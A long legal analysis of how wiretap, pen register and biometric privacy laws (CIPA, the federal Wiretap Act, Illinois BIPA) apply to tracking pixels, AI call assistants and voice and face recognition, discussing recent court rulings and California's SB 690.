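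The fullest analysis of "in transit" is in *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC*, which the Northern District of California decided on October 17, 2025. Jane Doe, who was diagnosed with anorexia in 2021, visited the website of a chain of eating disorder clinics in June 2022. The site promised that communications with the clinics were "100% confidential", but it contained the Meta Pixel, a tracking pixel from Facebook's owner. Doe started seeing the clinics' ads on Facebook the same day.

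Both sides asked for summary judgment. Judge Vince Chhabria first held that Meta had received the contents of a communication. A web address that only identifies a site does not count as contents, but these addresses revealed that Doe was researching anorexia and where to get treatment.

The parties agreed that the data went to Meta about 0.2 seconds after it went to the clinics' website. It reached Meta in encrypted packets, which Meta had to reassemble before its software could filter out information that the company did not want to store. Doe argued that this filtering amounted to reading her communications in transit. Chhabria disagreed because filtering was closer to sorting mail than to reading it, and because it happened after her communication had reached the website, where its transit ended. He admitted that the outcome was strange, because Meta's conduct was effectively the same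 whether it got the data a second before the website did or a second after.

Doe's better argument relied on the words "attempts to learn". If Meta captured a message in transit to learn its contents later, the capture was arguably part of an attempt to learn them. Chhabria found this plausible but rejected it for two reasons. Section 632 already covers recording, so Doe's reading of section 631 would make section 632 redundant for this kind of communication. The rule of lenity also applied, because CIPA is a criminal law even when a private person sues under it.

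The second reason is more convincing. Section 632 applies only to confidential communications and binds participants as well as outsiders, so the two sections could overlap without making either redundant. The listening clause also covers a message that "is being sent from, or received at" a place in California. Chhabria quoted these words but decided the case on "in transit" alone. A later plaintiff could argue that the quoted words extend the protected period at least until the recipient's system finishes receiving the message.

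Chhabria said he reached his conclusion "without a great deal of confidence". He called CIPA's language "a total mess" and complained that companies could not tell whether their online business was legal. He urged the legislature to "erase the board entirely and start writing something new". Until it did, he said, judges should generally choose the narrower reading. The September 2026 reform left section 631 unchanged.

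Other judges still decline to dismiss similar claims. In November 2026 a federal judge in California let a claim proceed against a laser hair removal chain, finding that a customer had plausibly alleged that her communications were read in transit, according to Law360's *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit*. Commenting on the dismissal of a federal suit against the insurer Blue Shield of California, Richards argues in *Calif. Wiretap Ruling May Reshape Pixel Tracking Litigation* that complaints about tracking pixels often misdescribe how browsers work.

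### Whether software can read

AI vendors have a harder time than advertising companies showing that they fall outside the definition of reading in *Torres* and *Doe*. Judge Chhabria, quoting an earlier case, required "some effort at understanding the substantive meaning" of a communication. Software that summarizes a complaint about a bill, or flags a caller as angry, makes such an effort in any ordinary sense, and does so during the call.

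A vendor could argue that only people can read and that no employee looked at the transcript. The evidence in *Gutierrez* about logins by Salesforce accounts suggests that Gutierrez's lawyers were also looking for a human reader. But *Ribas* treated a mechanical device as a possible second auditor, and the clause forbids trying "to learn" the contents as well as reading them. A company that advertises its software as able to understand callers would also find it awkward to argue in court that the software understands nothing.

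The timing defense would work better for a vendor that only recorded a call and transcribed it overnight, because under *Torres* and *Doe* the vendor would probably not have read anything in transit. The caller would have lost just as much privacy, but she would have to rely on section 632, which has no reading or transit requirement.

### RingCentral and the ordinary course of business

The Wiretap Act has an exception for providers of communication services that section 631 does not have in the same form. Megan Lisota called a dental clinic several times to ask about appointments. Heartland Dental handled administration for the clinic and had moved its phones to RingCentral, which sells internet telephone service with AI features. The software transcribed and summarized calls and analyzed callers' tone, and Heartland used it to spot missed chances to book appointments. Lisota sued RingCentral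 for eavesdropping and Heartland for arranging it.

On January 13, 2026, Judge Lindsay Jenkins of the Northern District of Illinois granted the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC*. An interception requires a device, and the act's definition excludes devices that a provider of communication services uses "in the ordinary course of its business". Some courts read that phrase broadly, to cover any legitimate business purpose. Judge Jenkins preferred the narrow reading, under which the provider must need the interception in some way to supply its service.

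Jenkins did not choose between the two readings, because she thought RingCentral satisfied even the narrow one. Lisota argued that nobody needs AI to connect a patient to a dentist, but RingCentral also sold live transcripts and summaries, which it could not supply without listening to the calls. Lisota's own complaint quoted its advertising for an "AI-powered business communications platform" with those features.

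Jenkins held that the remaining use, analyzing calls to improve RingCentral's algorithms, was at least "incidental" to the service. She contrasted it with older cases in which Google and Facebook had allegedly scanned private messages to target advertisements. Google had argued that advertising paid for Gmail, but Jenkins thought that funding a service was more clearly separate from the service itself than maintaining and improving it were.

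Her distinction between advertising and improvement is sensible, but the narrow reading limits the exception much less if the provider decides what its service is. A phone company could then bring almost any analysis of calls within the exception by selling it as a feature. Lisota had also argued that RingCentral used customers' calls to refine different products for other customers. Jenkins answered this partly by citing RingCentral's own statement that it processed data to improve "the Services". Evidence about which products the calls actually improved might have led to a different answer.

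The plaintiff's use of functional equivalence also helped the defense. Lisota had described RingCentral as comparable to a traditional telephone provider, and so did not dispute that it was the kind of company the exception covers. A notetaker or an automated order-taker would have to prove that it provides a communication service. Manatt reports that in another Illinois case, a court held that a hospital did not qualify because it only licensed software from someone else. Heartland escaped liability on a different ground, because it had not arranged an interception if RingCentral had not intercepted anything.

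A LexBlog post suggests that *Lisota* may also provide a defense to state wiretap claims, but that is doubtful in California. The legislature added an exemption for telephone companies to Section 631 in 2022, but a vendor whose software only listens to calls would struggle to qualify. California judges have also treated training on customers' calls as evidence that a vendor is an eavesdropper, while Jenkins treated it as part of the business. Her ruling was without prejudice, and National Law Review reports that Lisota has filed an amended complaint.

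### Whose consent counts

The Wiretap Act requires only one party's consent, given beforehand. A restaurant that installs an AI call tool has normally given it, so a caller who knows nothing about the tool usually has no federal claim. The consent does not count if the purpose of the interception was to commit a crime or tort. Courts ordinarily look for a wrong beyond the interception itself, since otherwise consent would almost never be a defense. A clinic that recorded patients to blackmail them could not rely on its own consent, but it would be much harder to show a criminal or tortious purpose for a vendor that intercepted calls to improve its product.

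The act also exempts the parties themselves, and *Lisota* shows how broadly federal courts define a party. Lisota had meant to call her dentist, not Heartland. Jenkins wrote that if Heartland's staff had picked up, Heartland was still a party, because party status under federal law depends on who took part in the call, not on whom the caller meant to reach. Heartland could then consent to RingCentral's software. If the clinic's own staff had answered, the clinic's consent would have mattered. Neither side had fully argued whether the clinic's contract with Heartland supplied that consent, and Jenkins left the question open.

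Under this approach, a company whose AI answers the phone for a pizza restaurant has a good federal defense, because it took part in the call. Judge Illston rejected the same argument under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), partly because the plaintiff, Taylor, thought she was talking to Domino's.

People who install a tool themselves have trouble claiming under either law that its maker eavesdropped on them. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception* (2025) describes a suit against Gen Digital over a product that checks the websites its users visit. The plaintiffs had called themselves the company's users, which was hard to reconcile with their claim that it was an unannounced listener, and they could not explain how the product could work without receiving some of their browsing data. The same reasoning would protect the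 maker of an AI browser assistant from claims by its own users, at least for data the assistant needs. It would not obviously apply to a claim by a friend whose private message the assistant read on the user's screen.

CIPA's all-party rule replaced earlier California laws that allowed a person to record a telephone conversation with one party's consent. A business in California therefore needs the caller's consent too, which it usually gets by warning her about the recording before she decides whether to stay on the line.

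### Software as a recording device

On August 1, 2025, a jury applied the all-party rule to software in a case about Flo, an app for tracking periods and ovulation. New users had to answer questions about their cycles and whether they wanted to become pregnant. The app contained a software development kit from Meta, a package of ready-made code for app makers, which sent information about the users' answers to Meta. Google and the analytics company Flurry settled before the trial, and Flo settled during it. The jurors unanimously found that Meta had violated section 632 by eavesdropping on or recording users' communications with the app without their consent.

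Section 632 of CIPA requires "an electronic amplifying or recording device", and Meta argued that a device must be a piece of equipment, not computer code. Judge James Donato rejected this argument in *Frasco v. Flo Health, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. Sept. 17, 2025). He reasoned that the legislature had not tied CIPA to any particular technology, and that in any case the jury could have treated each user's phone as the device, because Meta's code ran on it.

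For the first reason, Donato relied on CIPA's preamble, which mentions "new devices and techniques" for eavesdropping. Two months earlier, Bybee had read the same preamble as describing devices that already existed in 1967. Donato's reading seems more natural for a law that refers to "continual and increasing use", but his second reason is safer. A phone that runs recording software fits even a narrow definition of a device, and a laptop running an AI notetaker should too.

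Meta also said that it had received only a secondhand repetition, because the app sent it a separate message after the user had answered. Donato replied that Meta's own code captured each answer as the user tapped "Next". In *Doe*, Chhabria found that section 631 did not cover a similar copy because it was sent 0.2 seconds later. The two cases involve different sections, but the judges also disagree about whether a nearly simultaneous copy is a new message or part of the original one.

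Meta also argued that it had not acted intentionally, since Flo chose what to send and Meta had told developers not to send health information. Donato found enough evidence that Meta knew it was receiving such information and could have blocked it, but did not until just after the period covered by the suit. This finding matters to AI vendors because many of them rely on contracts that leave consent to their clients, and such a contract would be weak protection for a vendor that knew its clients were ignoring it.

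The defendants had pointed to a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* article as a sign that users knew about and accepted the sharing. But Meta asked the court to restrict evidence about the article, and the jury never learned its contents. The verdict therefore doesn't show how well an argument from press coverage would work.

Donato refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* (Grande, 2025) reported that by late September 2025 Meta was preparing to appeal and the users were seeking statutory damages that could reach billions of dollars. At a hearing on September 30, the users' lawyer estimated that about 1.6 million people might file claims. Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) reported that Donato favored the users' plan but did not rule that day. No report of a damages award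 against Meta had appeared by early December 2026.

The settlements with the other three companies total $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the firms representing the users. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reported that the judge said in late October 2026 he would approve them and cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5 percent. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* pointed out that a jury's verdict does not bind other courts. An appeal would let the Ninth Circuit decide whether code can be a recording device.

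## What counts as a pen register

In the Flo case, Judge Donato had to decide whether computer code could be a recording device. Plaintiffs have taken the same kind of argument much further with the pen register, another device that CIPA regulates. They argue that the code advertisers use to track website visitors does what a telephone company's number-logging equipment once did. Most of these trackers are not AI, but the theory is a functional equivalence argument. It first succeeded in 2023, and has since been raised in thousands of lawsuits and reached a state appeals court and then the legislature.

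### The telephone device and its definition

A telephone company attached a pen register to a customer's line at its central office. The device recorded each number the customer dialed, often with the time and length of the call, but no sound. A trap and trace device identified who was calling the customer. The term *pen register* comes from Samuel Morse's 1840 telegraph patent, which described a register that marked paper tape with a pen, according to Rijo's *Explaining pen register* (2026).

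In the 1970s, Baltimore police asked the telephone company to put a pen register on the line of Michael Lee Smith, a robbery suspect who was harassing his victim by phone. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, because Smith had voluntarily given the company the numbers he dialed. Congress added protection in 1986 with the Pen Register Act, which requires a court order. Investigators can get one by certifying that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation, a far lower standard than a wiretap requires.

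In the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, Congress redefined a pen register as "a device or process" that records or decodes "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information" from the equipment that sends a communication, but not the communication's contents. The words "routing" and "addressing" extended the law to the internet, and "process" let software qualify. In 2006 a federal court in Washington, D.C. held that the definition plainly covered information about email.

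California copied the definition almost word for word in 2015, and section 638.51 of its penal code now forbids anyone to install or use either device without a court order. Lawmakers drafted the measure to govern what police could do, working with the Los Angeles district attorney, the county sheriff and the American Civil Liberties Union. But they placed it in CIPA, which lets people sue for $5,000 per violation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the lawmakers had given "little, if any, thought" to how the ban would work online or with private lawsuits.

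### How Greenley turned software into a pen register

Kochava, a data broker, supplied app makers with a software development kit. The plaintiff in *Greenley v. Kochava* alleged that the kit secretly collected app users' locations and that Kochava sold the data to clients who wanted to target ads or study visits to their stores. Kochava argued that a pen register had to be a physical machine attached to a telephone line.

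The federal district court for southern California rejected that argument on July 27, 2023. It found the definition specific about the type of data but "vague and inclusive" about the tool, so a tool's output mattered more than its type. Software that identified consumers and linked data about them through "unique fingerprinting" could therefore count as a process under the definition.

The statute's text supports the court on what kind of tool can be a pen register, since "process" is a very broad word. The comparison of results is weaker, because police used a pen register to learn whom a known person was calling, whereas Kochava's software allegedly identified an unknown person and worked out where they had been.

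Later plaintiffs did not need to allege anything as elaborate as fingerprinting. In *Shah v. Fandom* (2024), they alleged that Fandom's gaming site GameSpot installed trackers that sent visitors' IP addresses to advertising companies. An IP address is a number that identifies a device or network on the internet, and a browser has to reveal one to load any page. Fandom argued that visitors had therefore disclosed their addresses voluntarily. The judge answered that giving an address to a website is not the same as agreeing that outside companies may have it. The reasoning in *Smith v. Maryland* would have favored Fandom, but that case concerned a constitutional right, while the California ban has its own consent rule.

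The judge admitted that the ruling might "unsettle the basic operating rules of the Internet" but left any narrowing to the legislature. Justice Sotomayor used a similar argument in *Duguid* to rule for Facebook. Deferring to the legislature can help either side, depending on how broadly the legislature wrote the definition.

By March 2024, one law firm had filed more than 120 pen register suits. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, which sponsored the reform, said that CIPA suits later rose from about 600 to 4,000, and the Assembly committee said that pen register claims made up most of the increase. The alliance's examples included Sweet E's Bakeshop, the Sacramento Food Bank and about 40 plumbing and heating companies, all pursued by one lawyer on behalf of another. A bakery cannot realistically apply for the court order that the statute requires, and the written exceptions, including the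 one for consent, cover only providers of communication services.

Federal judges in California nearly always accepted the theory. In one exception, in January 2026, a judge held that Apple's own apps were part of the source of a communication and not a separate process recording it. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that Judge Charles Breyer refused to let a digital content company appeal the question early to the Ninth Circuit, because the company had not shown enough disagreement about the issue. Many of the rulings he could point to had followed *Greenley* or a case that relied on it, so they were weaker evidence than their number suggests.

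### Why state judges disagreed

State trial judges mostly dismissed the same claims. In *Licea v. Hickory Farms* (2024), the judge distinguished *Greenley* because an IP address alone was not equivalent to fingerprinting. In *Casillas v. Transitions Optical* (2024), another judge wrote that the plaintiff was "merely describing what happens every time any user accesses any website".

Judges of the Los Angeles Superior Court reached opposite conclusions. In 2025, Judge David Cunningham III let a claim against Variety Media, an entertainment news publisher, continue, finding the published federal rulings persuasive. On May 27, 2026, Judge Gary Roberts dismissed *Blaker v. NetScout* without giving the plaintiff a chance to amend, according to Mintz, the firm that defended NetScout. He held that the pen register provisions apply only to telephone communications. Finnegan notes that the sections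 on how to obtain an order refer to attaching the device to a "telephone line".

Roberts also reasoned that the internet was in widespread use by 2015, so legislators who wanted to cover commercial websites would have mentioned them. Holmes made the same point about airplanes in *McBoyle*. The argument is stronger here than in a case about a 1967 statute, because legislators in 2015 knew about websites. But Congress had already rewritten the federal definition to reach the internet, and California adopted that version, so its legislators had less need to spell out what it covered.

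Other judges thought the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 should govern instead, which generally lets a business collect personal data if it gives notice and lets people opt out of the sale or sharing of their data. Fisher Phillips' *Courts Still Divided on Whether California Privacy Law Applies to Website Tracking* describes *Balabbo v. Wildflower Brands*, in which a Los Angeles judge thought the legislature could not have meant to criminalize what it had carefully regulated and permitted. But the 2018 act covers only businesses with large revenues or a substantial trade in personal data, so it would not apply to most of the bakeries and plumbers that the reform's supporters wanted to protect.

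### Variety Media and the direction of a message

Variety challenged Judge Cunningham's ruling before final judgment by asking the state Court of Appeal for a writ, an order directing a trial judge to correct a decision. The court issued a tentative ruling on August 21, 2026, four days before the scheduled argument, according to Captain Compliance's *Variety Media CIPA Ruling* (2026). A tentative ruling is a nonbinding draft that the court can change in its final opinion, which was due within 90 days of the case's submission. A published opinion would bind the state's trial courts.

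In *Variety Media, LLC v. Superior Court*, Sean Rose alleged that Variety's site caused trackers to send his IP address and device details to data brokers, who compiled profiles of visitors for sale to advertisers. The California Court of Appeal tentatively rejected Variety's main argument, that a pen register is a telephone device, because of what the legislature was trying to do in 2015. Federal law already restricted pen registers on the internet, and California had no statute under which its police could get an order to use one. A law limited to telephones would have exposed officers who collected internet data to federal liability for conduct that the legislature meant to authorize. The legislature also meant the state law to be more protective than the federal one, since California's constitution requires probable cause.

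This answers Judge Roberts well because it explains why the legislature might have included the internet without thinking about advertisers. It is weaker evidence that anyone wanted to regulate private websites, since the purpose it identifies concerns police. The statute extends to businesses because of the words "any person".

The judges also saw no conflict between CIPA and the Consumer Privacy Act. They read the act as making notice necessary but not sufficient for lawful collection, so CIPA can also require consent. Voters had also provided in 2020 that if the two laws conflict, the one that protects privacy more prevails.

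Rose still lost this round, on an argument that Variety first made in its reply brief: a pen register records where a communication is going, while a visitor's IP address shows where it came from. The judges concluded that a pen register must record information likely to identify the destination. They relied on how pen registers had historically worked and on the neighboring definition of a trap and trace device, which covers information "reasonably likely to identify the source" of a communication.

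The definition of a pen register does not contain that limit. A literal reader could say that an IP address is "addressing" information that the visitor's device transmits, and that legislators who wrote "source" into one definition could have written "destination" into the other. Bloomberg Law's *ScreenRant Owner Valnet Must Defend California Pen Register Suit* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in February 2026 to dismiss a case in which the website owner made a similar argument. The Court of Appeal's reading is still better, because it gives the two devices different functions and corrects the loose comparison in *Greenley*. Of the four premises, the plaintiff satisfies the one on wording, since software can be a pen register, but not the one on performance, since this software does something else.

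The judges proposed letting Rose amend his complaint because he had not had a chance to answer the new argument. His screenshots showed that the trackers had also recorded fields naming variety.com, the site he was visiting, which looks more like a destination. It was unclear whether the trackers had captured this as his browser contacted Variety or had reported it afterwards in a separate message. Judges Chhabria and Donato disagreed about much the same issue when they considered Meta's near-simultaneous copies.

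A plaintiff could instead call the tracker a trap and trace device, since it identifies the source of a message. But that definition covers "incoming" signals, and the visitor's device is sending the message. In *Aviles v. LiveRamp* (2025), the complaint did not allege that software collected contact information coming in to the plaintiff's own device, and a state judge found that it described only the normal working of the internet.

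The destination test could matter more for AI products than for advertising trackers. A browser assistant that logs every site its user opens records where a known person's communications go, much as the telephone device did. Its maker could rely on the Apple ruling to argue that the assistant is part of the user's own browser. That argument would be harder to make if another company's add-on kept the log.

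### Lenity and fair notice

Variety also invoked the rule of lenity, which favors the accused when a criminal statute is still unclear after ordinary interpretation. The rule gives people fair warning and keeps judges from creating crimes by stretching old statutes, leaving that to legislatures. It matters in a private suit because section 638.51 also carries up to a year in jail, and its words must mean the same thing in the suit as in a prosecution. The related fair-notice objection rests on the Constitution, which bars the government from punishing someone under a law too unclear to have warned them.

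The rule of lenity applies only when there is serious doubt about what a statute means, and almost any disputed statute is somewhat ambiguous. The Court of Appeal tentatively found that nobody had to guess at the meaning of the pen register definition. It added that federal courts had given fair notice by applying the identical definition to the internet for decades. The California Supreme Court has also instructed courts to interpret CIPA in the way that better protects privacy, which works against defendants.

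Judge Chhabria used lenity to rule for the defendant in *Doe*. The different results are consistent because he was interpreting the words "attempts to learn" in section 631 and had no comparable line of federal decisions to settle their meaning.

The court's answer on notice is convincing for a data broker with a legal department but less so for a plumber. The older federal authority largely concerned what investigators needed before collecting data about email and other internet traffic, and a plumber who knew of it might still not realize that an ordinary analytics tool raised the same issue. Courts do not require proof that a defendant read the law, but Holmes wanted the warning to be in language that ordinary people would understand. Limiting the definition of a pen register to tools that record destinations makes the warning clearer, because those tools do what the older device did.

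For AI companies, the federal decisions are the important part of this reasoning. A plaintiff suing over AI under the Massachusetts lie detector law (section 19B) or most of the other older statutes could not argue that the same words had long covered similar software.

### What SB 690 changed

The California legislature passed SB 690 unanimously on August 28, 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30. From January 1, 2027, only the state attorney general can sue a private business for a pen register or trap and trace violation that occurred on a website, online application or mobile application. According to Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA "Pen Register" Suits* (2026), the law also applies to pending claims in suits filed on or after January 1, 2025. Rose's case number dates from 2025, so the law may bar his suit even if he wins the right to amend his complaint. The committee's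 version did not affect final judgments, and it included a clause that would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down the retroactive part.

WilmerHale stresses that the conduct itself remains illegal. SB 690 does not settle whether a tracker is a pen register, and the answer still matters to the attorney general and in suits begun before 2025. ZwillGen's *Appeals Court Cases May Finally Provide CIPA Section 638.51 Guidance* describes a second appeal on the question, brought by the news agency Reuters. But the attorney general may rarely enforce the law. Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690* notes that the attorney general has had this power for over a decade and has not used it against tracking technology.

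The new limit does not obviously cover telephone calls. An AI service that answers a restaurant's phone will usually capture the caller's number, and a process that does this for incoming calls fits the definition of a trap and trace device. A caller could try the claim that website visitors have just lost. The restaurant has a good defense, because courts have distinguished people who record addressing information sent to them from outsiders who collect it. Whether the vendor shares that defense would depend on whether it is a party to the call, as in the dispute over ConverseNow. The vendor could also argue that its service is an "online application".

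Critics say the reform uses small businesses to protect large ones. The news organization CalMatters (2026) reported that Meta, Amazon, Google and X backed the bill, and that the Alliance for Legal Fairness spent more than $234,000 lobbying for it in two quarters of 2026. The alliance's founder is also general counsel of an industry coalition that includes Amazon, Meta and Google. The coalition searched court records for small-business owners and recruited them to testify. One owner, Gytahnna Loffgren, told CalMatters that her family's solar panel company faced a suit for over $35,000.

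The small businesses' complaints were real, but the critics are right that the law goes further than those complaints required. It has no size limit, so it protects Meta as fully as Loffgren. It seems unlikely to undermine the Flo verdict against Meta, as some feared it would, because that verdict rests on section 632, which the final bill left alone. The advocacy groups Ultraviolet and the Tech Oversight Project dropped their opposition after the bill's author narrowed it.

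In the signing letter quoted in Rijo's *Newsom bans one kind of private web tracking lawsuit* (2026), Governor Newsom blamed lawsuits "based on a statute written without today's complex technological landscape in mind". That description fits the 1967 sections better than the 2015 pen register ban. After Newsom called for further changes to CIPA, the coalition behind SB 690 said it would seek changes to section 631, on which most AI call cases depend.

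An earlier version of SB 690 would have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from CIPA's civil and criminal penalties, for wiretapping and secret recording as well as pen registers. The state Senate passed that version 35 to 0 before it stalled. Its list of business purposes came from the Consumer Privacy Act and included internal research for technological development and improving a service that the business owns or controls. A vendor that trained its models on customers' calls could have argued that the training qualified, provided it was reasonably necessary and proportionate. Opponents warned that companies could take people's information "to train AI", and the Assembly committee objected that the exemption could shield highly offensive intrusions. If legislators revive the exemption, claims like Taylor's could fail even where a court agrees that the vendor was eavesdropping.

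## What counts as a biometric identifier

Illinois's BIPA defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry (*740 ILCS 14/10*). It excludes photographs, signatures, demographic data, physical descriptions such as height or eye color, medical images, and information captured from a patient in a health care setting. The definition has no word as broad as "process", the word that let plaintiffs argue that software could be a pen register.

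The legislature wrote "means" rather than "includes" and added no clause about other similar data, so the list is closed. A person's walk or typing rhythm is therefore not a biometric identifier, even if software can reliably recognize people by it. The act also protects "biometric information", which is any information based on a listed identifier and used to identify someone, "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared".

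BIPA's list of biometric identifiers names results, not machines, so showing that an AI system resembles a fingerprint scanner does not help a plaintiff. She must identify a step at which the system produced a listed item from her own body. Functional equivalence still matters at that step because BIPA does not define "voiceprint". *Black's Law Dictionary* describes one as a "distinctive pattern of curved lines and whorls", which modern software does not need to draw. A court therefore has to accept that a set of numbers serving the same purpose is also a voiceprint. This is easy to accept if the numbers can distinguish one speaker from others, and most of the dispute has been over whether they can.

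### From audio to a speaker label

Meeting transcripts show who said what. When all the voices are on one audio track, software commonly separates them by a method that engineers call speaker diarization. Suppose Ana speaks, Ben answers, and Ana speaks again:

1. The software finds the stretches that contain speech and cuts them into segments, here A, B and C.
2. A neural network turns each segment into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its developers have trained it on many speakers, so that two segments of the same voice produce similar lists whatever the words are.
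3. The software measures how similar the lists are.
4. It groups the similar segments and gives each group a label.

Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. A is (0.6, 0.8, 0), B is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and C is (0.8, 0.6, 0). To compare two embeddings, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The highest possible score here is 1. A and C score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, A and B score 0.48, and B and C score 0.36. With a cutoff of 0.7, the software labels A and C "Speaker 1" and B "Speaker 2".

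So far the software has only matched two stretches of speech to one voice. Ana's name can come from the meeting platform, which tracks whose microphone is active, from a user who types it over the label, or from an embedding that the company stored with her name after an earlier meeting. Her voice identifies her only in the last case. But the embedding of her voice is the same in every case, so the company could use it to recognize her next time only if it keeps it.

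Face software also measures in two ways. Some programs locate landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and calculate the distances between them. Others compute an embedding of the whole face, a list of numbers that don't individually correspond to facial features. A few landmarks may show only that someone is smiling, while an embedding from a network trained to tell faces apart can identify a person if there is a named embedding to compare it with.

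### Facebook's face signatures

Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but his friends posted photographs of him there. The Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024) describes how the site's Tag Suggestions feature handled such photographs. The feature detected and cropped each face, centered and scaled the crop, and computed a "face signature", a string of numbers representing the crop. It then compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's Facebook friends who had turned on face recognition, and deleted the signature whether or not they matched.

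Judge Donato had granted Meta summary judgment on the consent claim, reasoning that the company could not possibly get consent from every stranger in a photograph. The appeals court rejected that reasoning because BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" data, which includes the data of people who have no relationship with the company. This part of the ruling helps anyone whose voice is picked up by a notetaker that somebody else installed.

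On June 17, 2024, however, the court upheld the judgment on a different ground, holding that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone. Zellmer had argued that identifiers need not meet this requirement, because legislators wrote "used to identify an individual" only into the definition of biometric information. The judges replied that an identifier, in ordinary English, is something that identifies, and that every item on the statute's list is unique to a person. They relied on *Bond v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat a woman's use of common chemicals against her husband's mistress as chemical warfare, although the statutory definition of a chemical weapon was broad enough to include them.

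The court's reading fits the act's purpose better than Zellmer's does. The legislature was worried about people who could not replace a compromised identifier, and a measurement that cannot distinguish one person from another does not create that danger. Zellmer's textual argument was still respectable, since legislators might have listed scans of face geometry because they thought all such scans could identify people.

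The judges then decided the case on the evidence. A Facebook product manager declared that the company could not identify non-users from their signatures. Zellmer pointed out that a signature could predict a person's age and gender, but the judges replied that gender narrows the possibilities only to about half the population, and that the software had once matched Zellmer to a woman.

The opinion is less convincing where it relies on the point that a signature cannot be reverse-engineered, because face recognition compares numbers and does not need to reconstruct the face. Zellmer was anonymous because Facebook had no template of him and kept the signature for a tiny fraction of a second. A signature made from a photograph of a friend of his could have identified the friend. The same kind of data can therefore be an identifier for one person and not for another, depending on what the company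 can compare it with. The court did not decide whether creating a signature and almost immediately deleting it counts as collecting it.

Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, noted that the Ninth Circuit is not ordinarily the leading authority on an Illinois statute, and predicted that BIPA litigation would slow considerably if other courts followed its ruling. The Illinois Supreme Court could still read the statute's list of biometric identifiers differently.

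### Clearview and the photographs

Clearview AI copied photographs from public websites, computed a "faceprint" from each face, and let its clients search the results with a picture of an unknown person. Plaintiffs could easily show that the faceprints could identify people, since identification was the service Clearview sold, but they had to overcome BIPA's exclusion of photographs from its definition of "biometric identifier."

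Clearview allegedly violated the act by computing faceprints, which are scans of face geometry. The act's definition of biometric *information* leaves out anything derived from an excluded item, such as a photograph. But its definition of a biometric *identifier* excludes only photographs, not scans made from them. If it also excluded those scans, the act would not cover much of the face recognition that companies sell.

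Clearview also argued that the First Amendment protected its business. An Illinois state court rejected that argument in 2021, according to the ACLU's *Illinois Court Rejects Clearview's Attempt to Halt Lawsuit Against Privacy-Destroying Surveillance*. A federal court in Chicago did the same in 2022. Inside Privacy's *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI* reports that the company also objected that it had scraped the images in New York, but the federal judge thought that issue depended too much on facts to decide yet. Both courts were ruling on motions to dismiss. The federal case then settled, so no one has tested the faceprint theory against evidence there, although the settlement has since collapsed.

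### When a recording becomes a voiceprint

BIPA does not regulate ordinary voice recordings, and companies that handle speech argue that these are what they make. The Illinois attorney general wrote in 2017 that a voiceprint, "which is a record of mechanical measurement", is different from a simple recording of a voice. Plaintiffs reply that software then measures the recording. They also have an advantage over people who sue about photographs, because the statute's exclusions list photographs but not recordings. The defense therefore depends entirely on what "voiceprint" means.

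Shannon Carpenter ordered from an AI voice assistant at a McDonald's drive-through in Lombard, Illinois, in early 2020. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation*, Judge Charles Norgle of the federal district court in Chicago declined to dismiss Carpenter's main BIPA claim on January 13, 2022. Carpenter's lawyers had found a patent for the technology, which described measuring features such as pitch, volume and duration. Norgle agreed with McDonald's that none of these features identifies anyone by itself, and neither does age, gender or accent. But the system might combine them into a voiceprint, and Carpenter alleged that McDonald's used it, along with license plate scanning, to recognize returning customers and suggest items based on earlier visits.

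Norgle also reasoned that because the assistant could interpret orders, it must analyze speech in a way a recorder does not. That is weak evidence of a voiceprint, because software can work out what someone said without identifying who said it. On this reasoning alone, every dictation program would collect voiceprints. The allegation about returning customers was much stronger, because a system that recognizes a customer by voice needs something that identifies him.

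In a footnote, Norgle rejected the argument that McDonald's had to have actually identified Carpenter. Collecting a voiceprint that "merely could be used" to identify him was enough. Norgle called the claim "far from proven", and no court tested it. The suit ended in a dismissal with prejudice, which bars Carpenter from filing it again, as Mealey's reported in *Customer, McDonald's*.

The fullest test of the recording defense so far is *Delgado v. Meta*, brought by an Illinois woman who used audio features on Facebook and Messenger. Judge Illston, who also decided Taylor's case against ConverseNow, refused to dismiss the voiceprint claim in February 2024. According to Biometric Update's *Takeaways from recent Meta BIPA decision*, she relied on a Meta patent for identifying users by voice and on a privacy notice telling users that Meta might identify them from recordings. The Northern District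 of California stressed in a later order that the Ninth Circuit had decided *Zellmer* only after the parties had exchanged evidence.

Once Delgado had that evidence, Meta moved for summary judgment. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reported that Illston denied the motion in May 2026 and unsealed her decision in June. Meta argued that it held "mere voice recordings" and had never used them to identify Delgado. Illston answered that "BIPA applies if it could". She found a genuine dispute over whether it could, because Delgado had evidence that Meta could link recordings to accounts and had systems for matching users by probability. She also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires enrollment, in which a person gives a voice sample under their name.

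Under BIPA, capability determines whether a piece of data can identify someone, whereas in Taylor's case it determined whether a vendor was an outsider to a conversation.

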